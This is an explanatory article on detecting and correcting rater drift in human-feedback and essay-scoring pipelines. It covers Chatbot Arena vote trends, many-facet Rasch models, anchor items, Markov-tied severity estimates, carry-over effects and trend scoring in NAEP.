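# Detecting and correcting rater drift in long-running human feedback pipelines

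## What rater drift is and how severity is measured

Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater, or a whole pool of raters, judges work of the same quality. A rater is any person or model that scores or labels work, such as an essay scorer, a contractor who compares chatbot answers, a reviewer, or a language model used in place of a human. Researchers in educational testing have studied drift for decades because an essay should get the same mark whether it is scored in the first week of a project or the third. Developers who use human judgments to train and evaluate AI systems now face the same problem.

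A large recent case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Fourteen of those pairs drew at least fifty votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

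Harder questions could produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues had no prompt text, but they controlled for conversation length and for tags marking language, content and difficulty. This lowered the monthly rise within a pair only from 1.71 to 1.57 percentage points, so most of the rise probably comes from changes in the voters. We can't tell from the votes whether they raised their standards or just got better at spotting flaws.

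In individual drift, one rater's standard moves while the others stay put, and a supervisor can catch it by comparing that rater with colleagues. Common drift is shared by all raters in a pool, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal it. The Arena case is mostly common drift. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen fixed models that voters judged most often. The same voters grew harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month among those active for at least a month (this is approximate because the log identifies voters by network address). Changes in the pool's membership also contributed, since voters who arrived later were harsher on their first recorded vote.

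### Severity, centrality and random error

Severity is a rater's tendency to score the same work lower than other raters do. The opposite tendency is leniency. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) points out that two models of identical quality can get different ratings because a harsher rater happened to score one of them.

Centrality, which is distinct from severity, is a rater's tendency to use only the middle of the scale, so that strong work scores too low and weak work too high. Extremity is the opposite tendency, to favor the ends. In *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2021) estimated severity and centrality for raters of writing tests used in German university admissions. The two were moderately correlated in one set of raters and uncorrelated in another, so a program can't rely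 on severity measurements alone to identify raters who overuse the middle of the scale.

With harm labels, a "severe" rater could be one who gives higher harm scores or one who gives lower scores, so the direction needs to be stated. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) code every question about hate speech so that a higher category means more hateful. A severe rater in their model gives lower scores and is therefore less likely to mark a comment as hateful. A content moderator would probably call the same rater lenient.

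Drift is a change in how a rater scores over time. A scorer who is half a point harsher than her colleagues in both January and June has not drifted in severity, and a fixed correction deals with the difference. If her severity changes between those months, the January correction will be wrong in June. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI feedback, separating relatively stable annotator characteristics from variation within a rater caused by the conditions of annotation. Drift can also involve more than severity. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, include changes in centrality and the effects of practice and fatigue among its types.

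Random error is harder to tell from drift, because either one can make a rater give the same item two different scores. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate one human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that an idea would come back. On a scale from 0 to 10 the second rating was 0.44 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual scores jumped around far more than that. The error in a single rating was about 1.6 points, so one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a change of mind. (That is 1.96 × √2 × 1.585; the √2 is there because both ratings carry error.)

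Averaging over all 63 people cuts the margin to under 0.6 points, so the average can reveal a shift too small to detect in any one person. By the definitions above, most of the result that Zhang and colleagues describe as drift looks like random error, with at most a small upward trend.

### How human feedback trains a model

Many of these judgments enter AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model generates two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. This choice, sometimes recorded with its strength, is called a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then adjust the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels, unlike the answers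 in a mathematics dataset, are not ground truth, because raters make them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

The usual link between labels and reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θA − θB)

Here θA and θB are the qualities of the two responses. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. If the two responses are equally good, raters choose A half the time. If A is one unit better, they choose it 73% of the time.

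To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number, the reward r, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. For each label they minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the reward of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a single reward has no absolute meaning. Similarly, a rater who is equally harsh on both responses still picks the same winner, so severity largely cancels out. This fits the Arena votes from January to August 2024, when "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

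A safety label lacks that protection. The rater judges whether, or how badly, a text or an AI response breaks a safety rule. They rely on a standard they hold in mind, with no second response for comparison, so a change in that standard changes the labels.

Timing makes this worse. Some developers use what *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls offline RLHF, training on a fixed dataset they gathered beforehand, while others use online RLHF, collecting more preference data as they go. In a pipeline of successive batches, raters judge the current model, training ideally improves it, and raters then judge the improved version, so the work changes over the same weeks in which the raters may be changing. Rater pools are also often small. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast the large, highly trained pools of the big testing companies, where a few unusual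 raters have little effect, with pools of crowdsourced or temporary annotators, where a few can noticeably affect the labels.

### The many-facet Rasch model

To put a number on severity, testing researchers commonly use the many-facet Rasch model, which splits a rating into the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

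P_k is the probability that the rater gives category k, and P_(k−1) is the probability that the rater gives the category just below it. On a scale of poor, fair, good and excellent, for example, these could be the probabilities of "good" and "fair". The left side is the log-odds of the higher category against the lower one, measured in logits. At 0 logits the two are equally likely. When the rater gives one of the two, it is the higher one 73% of the time at 1 logit, 88% at 2 logits, and 27% at −1 logit.

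On the right, θ is the quality of the piece of work. δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since a high score may be harder to get on factual accuracy than on coherence. ρ is the severity of the rater, with larger values meaning a harsher rater. τ_k is the threshold for the step from category k−1 to category k, since the step from "good" to "excellent" may be harder than the one from "poor" to "fair". Because all four terms are on the same scale, half a logit of extra severity lowers a response's expected rating exactly as much as half a logit of lower quality.

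The simplest version has two categories, pass and fail, with δ and τ both 0. The probability of a pass is then σ(θ − ρ). A response at θ = 1.0 passes 73% of the time with a rater of severity 0. If the rater drifts to a severity of 0.5 over some weeks, the same response passes σ(0.5) = 62% of the time, a loss of 11 percentage points. For a very good response at θ = 3.0, the same drift lowers the pass rate only from 95% to 92%. Measuring the loss on middling responses and adding 11 points to every pass rate would therefore overcorrect the best responses, which is one reason to make the correction in logits.

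Centrality shows up in the thresholds. The formula above has one set of τ values for all raters, while Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a variant in which each rater has a separate set. When a rater overuses the middle categories, the low thresholds drop and the high ones rise, because the middle categories now cover a wider range of work. Eckes and Jin also fit a model that expresses this as a multiplier on the thresholds. If a four-category scale has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, and δ and ρ are 0, a response at θ = 1.5 gets the top score 57% of the time. Doubling the thresholds to −2, 0 and 2 reduces that to 33%. The chance that a weak response at θ = −1.5 gets the bottom score falls by the same amount. The rater's ρ is 0 throughout, so the severity estimate alone would not reveal the problem.

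Estimating severity requires overlap, meaning that more than one rater judges some of the items. If one rater scores only the first half of a batch and another only the second half, a gap between their averages could come from a difference between the raters or between the items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per output as an example, and add that repeated ratings are not enough if separate groups of raters never share any items. The basic model gives each rater a single severity for the whole project, though extended versions estimate one for each period.

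### Why ratings alone cannot separate harsher raters from better work

Overlap lets analysts compare raters with one another. It does not tell them whether everyone moved. Suppose that between two periods every response gets better by some constant c, and every rater gets harsher by the same c. The model's right-hand side becomes

(θ + c) − δ − (ρ + c) − τ_k = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

and the constant disappears. This holds for every response, rater and category, so every predicted rating is the same as before. In the pass/fail example:

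| Period and scenario | Quality θ | Severity ρ | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1.0 | 0 | 73% |
| Second period, nothing changed | 1.0 | 0 | 73% |
| Second period, better work and harsher raters | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Second period, worse work and more lenient raters | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, and collecting more ratings of new work would not solve it. To produce estimates, analysts have to impose a convention, commonly that the raters' average severity is zero. If they impose it separately in each period, they assume that raters do not drift together, and any shared drift ends up in the estimates of quality.

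Chatbot Arena as a whole looks much like the third row of the table. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so someone who saw only those two percentages would conclude that the models had not improved.

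Having some of the same raters in both periods is only a limited help. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, imagines four raters, A, B, C and D, whose severities are known from earlier administrations of a test. In the next administration, A and C look more lenient relative to B and D than they did before. Either A and C have become more lenient or B and D have become more severe, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations. O'Neill advises looking at which raters have been stable in the past, using enough of them that one or two deviants stand out, and treating a rater whose severity has changed as a new rater. This is sensible, but it relies on most of the raters staying stable. If all four become more severe by the same amount, their relative positions don't change and the check doesn't detect the drift.

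### Anchors

An anchor is an item that raters judge again at a different time, or that different raters judge, so that their scales can be linked. An old response works as an anchor across time because its text is fixed, so a change in its ratings cannot be explained by a rise of c in its θ.

Suppose raters score the response at θ = 1.0 again, mixed in with the second period's work, and its pass rate is 62% instead of 73%. Since θ is fixed, ρ must be 0.5. If the new work in that period passes 73% of the time, its quality must be 1.5, so the third row of the table is correct.

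Testing programs do this when they later rescore a set of old responses, which Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) call trend scoring in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. The repeated research idea in the Duke study served the same purpose. On Arena, the unchanged models served as unplanned anchors. For each frequently judged model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. These anchors are imperfect because a fixed model still receives new prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest fixed pairs of prompt and answer as a stricter kind.

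Detecting drift with anchors can take many judgments. A drop from 73% to 62% is easy to miss with 50 independent anchor judgments in each period, because the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. Reducing it to below 5 points takes around 200 judgments in each period. The method also assumes that raters treat anchors as they treat ordinary work. If they recognise an anchor and remember their old score, their anchor scores will look stable while their other scores drift. And if they have grown harsher about only one kind of response, anchors of another kind will not show the change.

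### Agreement between raters

Labeling projects often report agreement between raters as their evidence of quality, but agreement cannot detect common drift. If two raters both move from severity 0 to 0.5, the gap between them stays at zero. Their raw rate of agreement changes a little, but the direction depends on the response. If they judge independently, it falls from 61% to 53% on a response at θ = 1.0 and rises from 61% to 70% on one at θ = −1.0. A drop of half a logit in the quality of the work, with the raters unchanged, would produce exactly the same figures.

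*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that reliable ratings can still be biased, since several raters can agree on a biased assessment. It adds that raters of very different severity *should* disagree about the same comment, and that this is acceptable as long as each rater is consistent. Sachdeva and Boudol found a related failure among language models acting as raters. Nine models agreed well on whether a comment calls for violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the thresholds between the answer categories were out of order, so the scale was not working as intended.

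A project without anchors has to assume that there was no common drift, and it is better to state that assumption openly. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which follows an AI agent's scores from two reviewers over successive batches, states as a formal assumption that the reviewers' standards did not drift together, because such drift could not be distinguished from a change in the agent.

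## Essay scorers tracked through a scoring session

A testing program that measures rater severity only at the end of a project can correct the scores but can't help the raters. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to measure drift during scoring. Their raters scored essays from the Golden State Examination, a test for California high-school students. Hoskens and Wilson estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the table leaders, who supervised groups of raters. The leaders interpreted the results and reported back to the raters.

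The raters drifted towards the mean of the group, as one would hope if the feedback worked. But Hoskens and Wilson could not attribute this to the feedback, because their planned comparison with a control condition failed. They believed the cause was contamination at the level of the table leaders. Presumably a leader who had learned something from the figures could not keep it from influencing the advice they gave to everyone else. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes the outcome as a controlled test in which feedback did not succeed. It is safer to say the test failed to separate the two conditions, which leaves open whether feedback helped.

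Without a working control, some of the movement towards the mean could also be an artifact. Suppose the true severities in a pool have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, and each period's estimate has a random error of 0.3. A rater whose first estimate is 1.0 will then, on average, come out at 0.64 in the next period without having changed, because part of the first estimate was random error. This is regression to the mean, and it is strongest for the extreme raters, whom a leader is most likely to speak to. It does not shrink the spread of the whole pool, so a steady narrowing of all the estimates over five periods would be better evidence of real convergence than the improvement of a few extreme raters.

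Park reports that an earlier study, Wilson and Case (2000), estimated rater severity over half-day intervals and found it practical to give raters interpretable feedback that often. Raters still drifted significantly between periods, and the feedback helped some more than others.

One reason may be that a severity estimate is hard to act on. A rater who hears that she is 0.4 logits harsher than her colleagues doesn't know which essays she scored too low, or why. For *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, the testing organization ETS surveyed 36 raters from three of its testing programs. Their answers indicated that feedback on accuracy is useful when it is immediate, concise, and specific about why a score was wrong. Such feedback requires essays whose correct scores have already been settled.

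### Telling changes in severity, accuracy and scale use apart

Wolfe, Myford, Engelhard and colleagues (2007) used benchmark essays to study readers (the program's word for raters) in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*. Each exam essay got a single rating, so there was no overlap from which to estimate the readers' severity. Before scoring began, a panel of highly experienced readers chose the benchmark essays and agreed on a rating for each. The researchers distributed copies to the readers during scoring to link their ratings. They also recorded when each reader started and finished every packet of essays, to place the ratings in time.

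Benchmarks of this kind resemble validity papers, which programs mix into a scorer's normal work without identifying them. Because the panel set the benchmark ratings beforehand, these essays can also reveal drift that the scorers share, as long as the scorers treat them like other essays.

Wolfe, Myford and colleagues looked for three kinds of change: in severity, in accuracy, and in the use of individual scale categories. A made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose a reader matches the panel exactly on six benchmark essays in the morning. In the afternoon she rates six more, for which the panel's ratings are again 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Here are three ways in which she could have changed:

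| Reader in the afternoon | Her ratings | Average gap from panel | Standard deviation of ratings | Correlation with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| More severe | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | −1 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Less accurate | 4, 2, 3, 8, 6, 7 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.79 |
| More central | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The less accurate reader and the more central one both miss the panel's rating by 1.3 points on average, so a program that tracked only the size of errors would not distinguish between them. Their ratings need different corrections. The central reader still puts the essays in nearly the right order, so an analyst could stretch her ratings back out. Rescaling cannot fix the less accurate reader's ratings because she has put some of the essays in the wrong order, and those essays need a second reader.

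In a many-facet Rasch model, a change in severity appears in ρ and a change in the use of categories appears in the thresholds. Accuracy is harder to locate, because the basic model has no term for it. Analysts look at the residuals, the gaps between the ratings a reader gave and the ratings the model predicts. They commonly use two summaries, both of which come out near 1 when the residuals are about as large as the model predicts:

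outfit = average of (observed − expected)² / variance

infit = sum of (observed − expected)² / sum of variances

A single highly unexpected rating on a very good or very bad essay can raise outfit sharply, while infit gives more weight to essays whose ratings were hard to predict. Values well above 1 on either statistic suggest that the rater is erratic.

An analyst should let severity vary by period before concluding anything about a reader's accuracy. If the model gives each reader one severity for the whole project and a reader moves from −0.5 to 0.5 halfway through, the model will predict her ratings from a severity near 0. Her ratings will then be higher than predicted in the first half and lower in the second, and the fit statistics may make her look erratic even though she was consistent within each half.

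Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied statistical indices for accuracy and scale use to the 2002 Advanced Placement exam. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, while others changed their use of the scale categories. A program that monitors only severity will therefore miss some drift. But each added index produces more false alarms. A test at the 5% level will flag about five of every hundred steady raters, and running three such tests in each of several periods will flag many more.

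The evidence that the method can find drift came partly from simulation. According to Park, *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* generated ratings from a Rasch model, shifted some raters' severity between occasions, and checked whether the analysis could recover the shifts. Harik and colleagues (2009) criticized these simulations as unrealistic because each contained only one pattern of drift, whereas in a real pool some raters may get harsher while others lose accuracy.

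### A severity for each rater in each period

The simplest way to put time into the model is to add one term per period, which all raters share:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ_r − β_t − τ_k

Here ρ_r is the usual severity of rater r, and β_t is the extra severity of the whole pool in period t. β_t can show that the pool was harsher on Thursday, but not which raters changed. If one rater becomes harsher and another more lenient by the same amount, β_t doesn't change.

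To follow individuals, analysts replace both terms with a separate severity for each rater in each period:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ_rt − τ_k

Hoskens and Wilson gave each rater a separate severity for every combination of test item and period, because a rater may get harsher on one question but not on another (described in Uto, 2022, *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*).

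Park describes a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000) that fitted the model separately for each of seven days, using 16 raters' scores for 8,285 elementary school students. They found that the same rater's severity differed significantly between days. By themselves, separate daily fits like these can show only which raters moved relative to the others, so they can't reveal drift common to all raters.

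Uto's own data came from a design that avoids the difficulty. Ten raters scored the same 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, about a quarter each day, and each rater received the essays in a different random order. An essay that one rater scored on the first day might reach another on the fourth, and its quality was the same on both days, so the ordinary essays served as anchors. If every rater had become harsher on the fourth day, the essays each rater scored that day would have received lower ratings than other raters gave them earlier. The design requires nothing beyond the overlap itself, but it only works if all the essays are available at the start. When new work arrives every week, raters have to judge some old items again.

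Estimating a separate severity for each rater on each day also leaves less data for each estimate. Ten raters over four days need 40 severities instead of 10, each estimated from about 33 essays. If only two of the ten raters scored each essay, that number would fall to about seven.

### Tying each period to the one before

In the version above, the estimate for Tuesday makes no use of what the analyst knows about the same rater on Monday. Uto argues that this wastes information, because earlier studies found that some raters stay stable and that others tend to change gradually. His model therefore ties each severity to the previous one:

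ρ_r1 ~ Normal(0, 1)

ρ_rt ~ Normal(ρ_r,t−1, σ_r) for t > 1

In the second line, a rater's severity in each period is the previous period's severity plus a random step. The standard deviation of the step, σ_r, differs by rater. It will be close to zero for a rater whose severity is steady and large for one whose severity changes a lot, so it also measures how much each rater drifts. The sequence is a Markov chain, because each value depends on the past only through the value just before it. Uto also gives each rater their own set of thresholds, to keep centrality separate from severity.

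A simplified calculation shows what the tie does. Suppose an analyst knows that a rater's severity was 0 in the last period. From this period's ratings alone, the analyst would estimate it at 1, with a standard error of s. Combining the two gives an estimate of

σ² / (σ² + s²)

If σ is 0.15 and s is 0.3, the estimate is 0.2. The model attributes most of the apparent jump to noise, which is right for a rater who normally moves by 0.15. But if the rater really did change by 1 overnight, perhaps after a talk with a supervisor, the estimate leaves out four-fifths of the change. If more ratings reduce s to 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.69. If the rater has often made large moves and σ is 0.7, the estimate is 0.84 even with s at 0.3.

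So the tie between periods causes the most error for a normally steady rater who changes once, suddenly, in a period with few ratings. Because the model estimates all periods together, it may also pull its estimate for the period before the jump towards the new level.

Uto measured the benefit with simulated ratings from 100, 200 or 500 examinees, five or ten raters, and three or five periods. He made 60% of the raters mostly stable and gave the other 40% stronger drift. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the estimates, averaged over these conditions. One unit equals about 1.7 logits because Uto multiplies the right-hand side of the model by 1.7.

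| Raters per essay | Severity error, no tie | Severity error, with tie | Essay quality error, no tie | Essay quality error, with tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five or ten | 0.244 | 0.165 | 0.329 | 0.322 |
| Three | 0.336 | 0.247 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Two | 0.401 | 0.277 | 0.569 | 0.552 |

The tie reduces the error in severity by 0.079 when every rater scores every essay, by 0.089 with three raters per essay, and by 0.124 with two. Uto concludes that the tie tends to help more when data are sparse. This is true in absolute terms, but the tie removes a similar fraction of the error in each case, about 32%, 26% and 31%.

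The tie improves the essays' quality estimates by only 2–3%, whereas going from two raters per essay to all of them reduces the error by about 40%. A program that wants fairer scores should spend its money on more raters per essay first. The tie is more useful for identifying which raters are drifting, particularly when the data are very sparse. In the sparsest condition, with 100 essays, ten raters, five periods and two raters per essay, each severity estimate is based on about four ratings, and the tie cuts its error from 0.626 to 0.430.

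These simulations favor the tie because Uto generated the ratings from the same model he then fitted. They include raters who take large steps, but none who stay steady apart from a single change.

The analyst also has to choose a prior distribution for σ_r, which sets how much drift to expect. Uto tried several settings on simulated data. A prior that strongly favored tiny steps flattened real drift, especially with few raters per essay. One that allowed large steps made steady raters appear to drift. His default lies in between, with a median step of about 0.14. On the real essays, two measures of model fit also favored the default, but by one of them it beat the next looser setting by only 1.4 points out of more than 4,600. Because the data provided little basis for the choice, an analyst should check whether the same raters stand out under other settings.

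### What the real scorers did

Besides the ten ordinary raters, Uto recruited five who followed instructions to distort their scoring. Rater 11 was told to get gradually harsher over the four days, Rater 12 to get gradually more lenient, and Rater 13 to change direction every day. The other two were told to favor particular score categories. The table gives the estimated severities of a few raters, in the same units as before, and the average for the ten ordinary raters, calculated from Uto's estimates.

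| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Step size σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (ordinary) | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| 6 (ordinary) | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 4 (ordinary) | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 11 (told to get harsher) | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 13 (told to alternate) | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Average of the ten ordinary raters | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.31 | |

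Uto identifies four of the ten ordinary raters as having drifted. Rater 4's severity changed every day, over a range of 0.58 (about one logit). Rater 6 became more lenient by 0.46 (0.8 logits) over three days. Raters 2 and 8 became harsher by 0.18 and 0.20, then stayed at those levels. The other six were roughly stable.

The average of the ten raters moved by no more than 0.05. A model with only a shared term for each day would have shown almost no drift, even though two raters had moved by most of a logit or more. Stable differences between the raters were larger still. On the first day, the harshest ordinary rater and the most lenient were 1.38 units apart, more than twice the largest movement by any ordinary rater.

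The estimates for the instructed raters show that the tie can allow abrupt changes. Rater 11's severity jumped by 1.14 between the second and third days, and the model estimated a large σ instead of smoothing the jump away. Rater 13's estimates go up, down and up again, as instructed. The instructions also called for more severity on day four than on day two, but the two estimates are practically equal, at 0.17 and 0.16. The rater may not have fully achieved the increase, or the model may have shrunk the difference. We can't tell which, because a human rater's true severities are unknown.

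Every rater in this study scored every essay, at a rate of about 33 essays a day. That is a lot of data, so the results for Rater 13 don't show that the model would handle an abrupt change in a sparse design.

On one standard measure of fit, where lower is better, giving the ten ordinary raters separate thresholds lowered their figure by about 127 points, and adding the tie lowered it by another 18. On the second measure, a model in which these raters shared thresholds did slightly better. Adding the tie improved the fit on both measures.

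### Carry-over from one item to the next

Some changes happen too quickly to detect by dividing a session into periods. A rater who has just read a brilliant essay may be hard on the next one. Park cites Hughes and Keeling (1984), who expected essays to score higher after a poor essay if such context effects were present. Giving scorers model essays for comparison did not reduce the effect.

In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) build this effect into the model. A rater's bias on the current item is, on average, a constant c times the quality of the previous item, and c differs between raters. They call this anchoring, which is unrelated to anchor items. If c is 0.2, a rater is 0.3 logits harsher after an item at θ = 1.5 and 0.3 logits more lenient after one at θ = −1.5. An average response that otherwise had an even chance of passing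 would then pass 43% of the time after the stronger item and 57% after the weaker one.

The model also has a discrimination term, φ, that multiplies the gap between quality and difficulty:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = φ (θ − difficulty and severity terms)

A rater's scores respond strongly to differences in quality when φ is high and hardly at all when it is near zero. Mignemi and colleagues let φ change smoothly with an item's position in the rater's sequence, so it could rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire.

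The 2026 model therefore complements Uto's model more than it replaces it. Uto's model ties a rater's severity in each period to the same rater's severity in the previous one. The 2026 model holds a rater's underlying severity on each criterion constant, while the carry-over from the previous item and the sharpness of the ratings change. Its estimates would not show that a rater had slowly become half a logit harsher over a week.

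Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on odor ratings from 100 participants chosen at random from a larger study. Each participant had smelled ten odors at home, and the ratings covered how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible each odor was. Average discrimination rose from 0.86 on the first odor to a peak of about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then dipped to about 1.05 on the tenth. The same difference between two odors therefore had about 28% more effect on the log-odds at the peak than at the start. The uncertainty interval for the first odor did not overlap with those for the seventh and eighth, so the early improvement looks real. The final dip occurs at a single position and could easily be noise.

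The evidence for the carry-over effect is weaker. Some raters had large estimates of c, but their 95% intervals still included zero, as expected when each rated only ten odors. Adding carry-over and changing discrimination together improved the model's fit score by 13.8 points. Earlier additions had allowed a rater to be unusually harsh or lenient on a particular odor, and an odor to do unusually well or badly on a particular question. Those improved the score by about 1,500 points, so most of what the model explains in these data is unrelated to order.

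The model has two limits that matter for longer projects. It uses the same trend in discrimination for all raters, so it does not fit a separate curve for a rater who tires while the others are still improving. The curve is also smooth, so Mignemi and colleagues note that sudden changes from fatigue or recalibration may need a different kind of model.

### Adjusting scores for estimated severity

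Analysts can use an estimate of a rater's severity to adjust the scores. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes statistical correction as the last opportunity to reduce rater inaccuracy, after chances to retrain raters or rescore their work. Whether the adjustment helps depends on how well the program can estimate severity and how steady the severity was.

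Even when every essay is scored twice, raters may have few essays in common. In an example from Park, ten raters score 1,080 essays, with two raters per essay. The raters form a ring, so each shares essays with only two others. The least busy rater scores 50 essays, 20 with one neighbor and 30 with the other. Comparing this rater with someone on the far side of the ring takes a chain of five comparisons, each of which adds error. This may be acceptable for estimating one severity per rater over the whole project. If the project is divided into five periods, however, the same rater has only ten essays in each. And if both raters always score an essay in the same period, no essay links one period to the next.

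The other requirement is that a rater's severity stays about the same within each period. Suppose a rater's severity rises steadily from 0 to 1 logit over a day, and the analyst adjusts all of that day's scores by the average, 0.5. The first essays of the morning, which needed no correction, get half a logit too much credit, and the last ones of the afternoon get half a logit too little.

Shorter periods reduce this error but contain fewer ratings. The table shows the tradeoff for a rater who makes 200 pass/fail judgments while drifting steadily by one logit. It optimistically assumes that the analyst knows the quality of every response and that each response has about an even chance of passing.

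| Periods | Judgments in each | Largest error from drift within a period | Standard error of severity | Typical combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Splitting the scoring session into two periods works best here. Eight periods work less well than one, even though they follow the drift much more closely. Uto's method of linking the periods makes short ones more likely to work well, because each period's estimate also uses data from neighboring periods.

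If a table leader speaks to a rater at noon and the rater's severity changes at once, a period from ten until two will mix two severities. It makes sense to start a new period whenever someone gives feedback or retrains the raters. An analyst who uses a Markov tie should probably also loosen it at those points, because the feedback was meant to cause a sudden change.

Small drift may not be worth correcting. An adjustment removes the drift but adds estimation error, so it makes scores more accurate on average only if the drift is larger than that error. In Uto's simulations with 100 essays and ten raters who scored everything, the typical error in estimated severity was 0.16 with three periods and 0.24 with five. Raters 2 and 8 in his real data shifted by similar amounts, 0.18 and 0.20. The case for adjusting the scores of Raters 4 and 6 is much stronger.

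Estimates of rater severity also go out of date. Park reports that Harik and colleagues (2009) adjusted the scores of a clinical skills examination for differences in severity. The adjustment worked within one to two months, but applying earlier severity estimates after as little as five to six months was ineffective and even counterproductive. McKinley and Boulet (2004), who also studied clinical skills scoring, followed raters over three months and found that some who had seemed stable drifted significantly. A rater's good record over a few weeks is therefore not a reason to stop measuring.

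The effect of rater drift on final results depends on how the ratings are processed afterwards. In Park's simulations, drift in severity had only a minimal effect on how accurately a model sorted essays into score levels, while changes in discrimination mattered more. The model estimated how strict each rater was when sorting the essays, so it could adjust for a shift in severity, whereas raw scores include no such adjustment.

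Rater drift can have only a small effect on a whole test. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that raters became slightly more severe on some traits of English essays and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. Opposite drifts may not cancel out in this way when each rating is used separately.

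## Rescoring old papers to compare scorers across years

Testing programs that report trends need to know whether this year's scorers are harsher than the people who scored the same question four years ago, because a change in harshness could make students appear to improve or decline. Tracking scorers through a session can only show changes within that session, such as between Monday and Thursday.

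The usual method is trend scoring, which uses old responses as anchors. The program mixes responses from an earlier administration into the new year's work, and the current scorers score them again. Suppose the average score on a question rises from 2.0 to 2.3 between two administrations, and the new scorers give a representative sample of the old responses an average of 2.2 instead of the original 2.0. About 0.2 of the increase then comes from more lenient scoring, and the remaining 0.1 from better answers.

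### How the National Assessment runs the check

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students in mathematics, reading and other subjects, and reports how the results change over time. According to NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs NAEP, 128 scorers handled about 2.1 million written answers in mathematics in 2022, and 231 handled about 1.5 million in reading. Scorers work on one question at a time, usually in teams of 10 to 12.

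Within each NAEP assessment year, a second scorer rescores a random sample of responses to each question, about 1,000 in the large assessments and 500 in smaller ones. Across years, the current scorers rescore a pool of responses from the previous assessment. For example, NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers three reading questions for nine-year-olds, each with 1,000 responses from 2012 that scorers rescored in 2020. Exact agreement, the share of responses that got the same score both times, was 77%, 93% and 83%.

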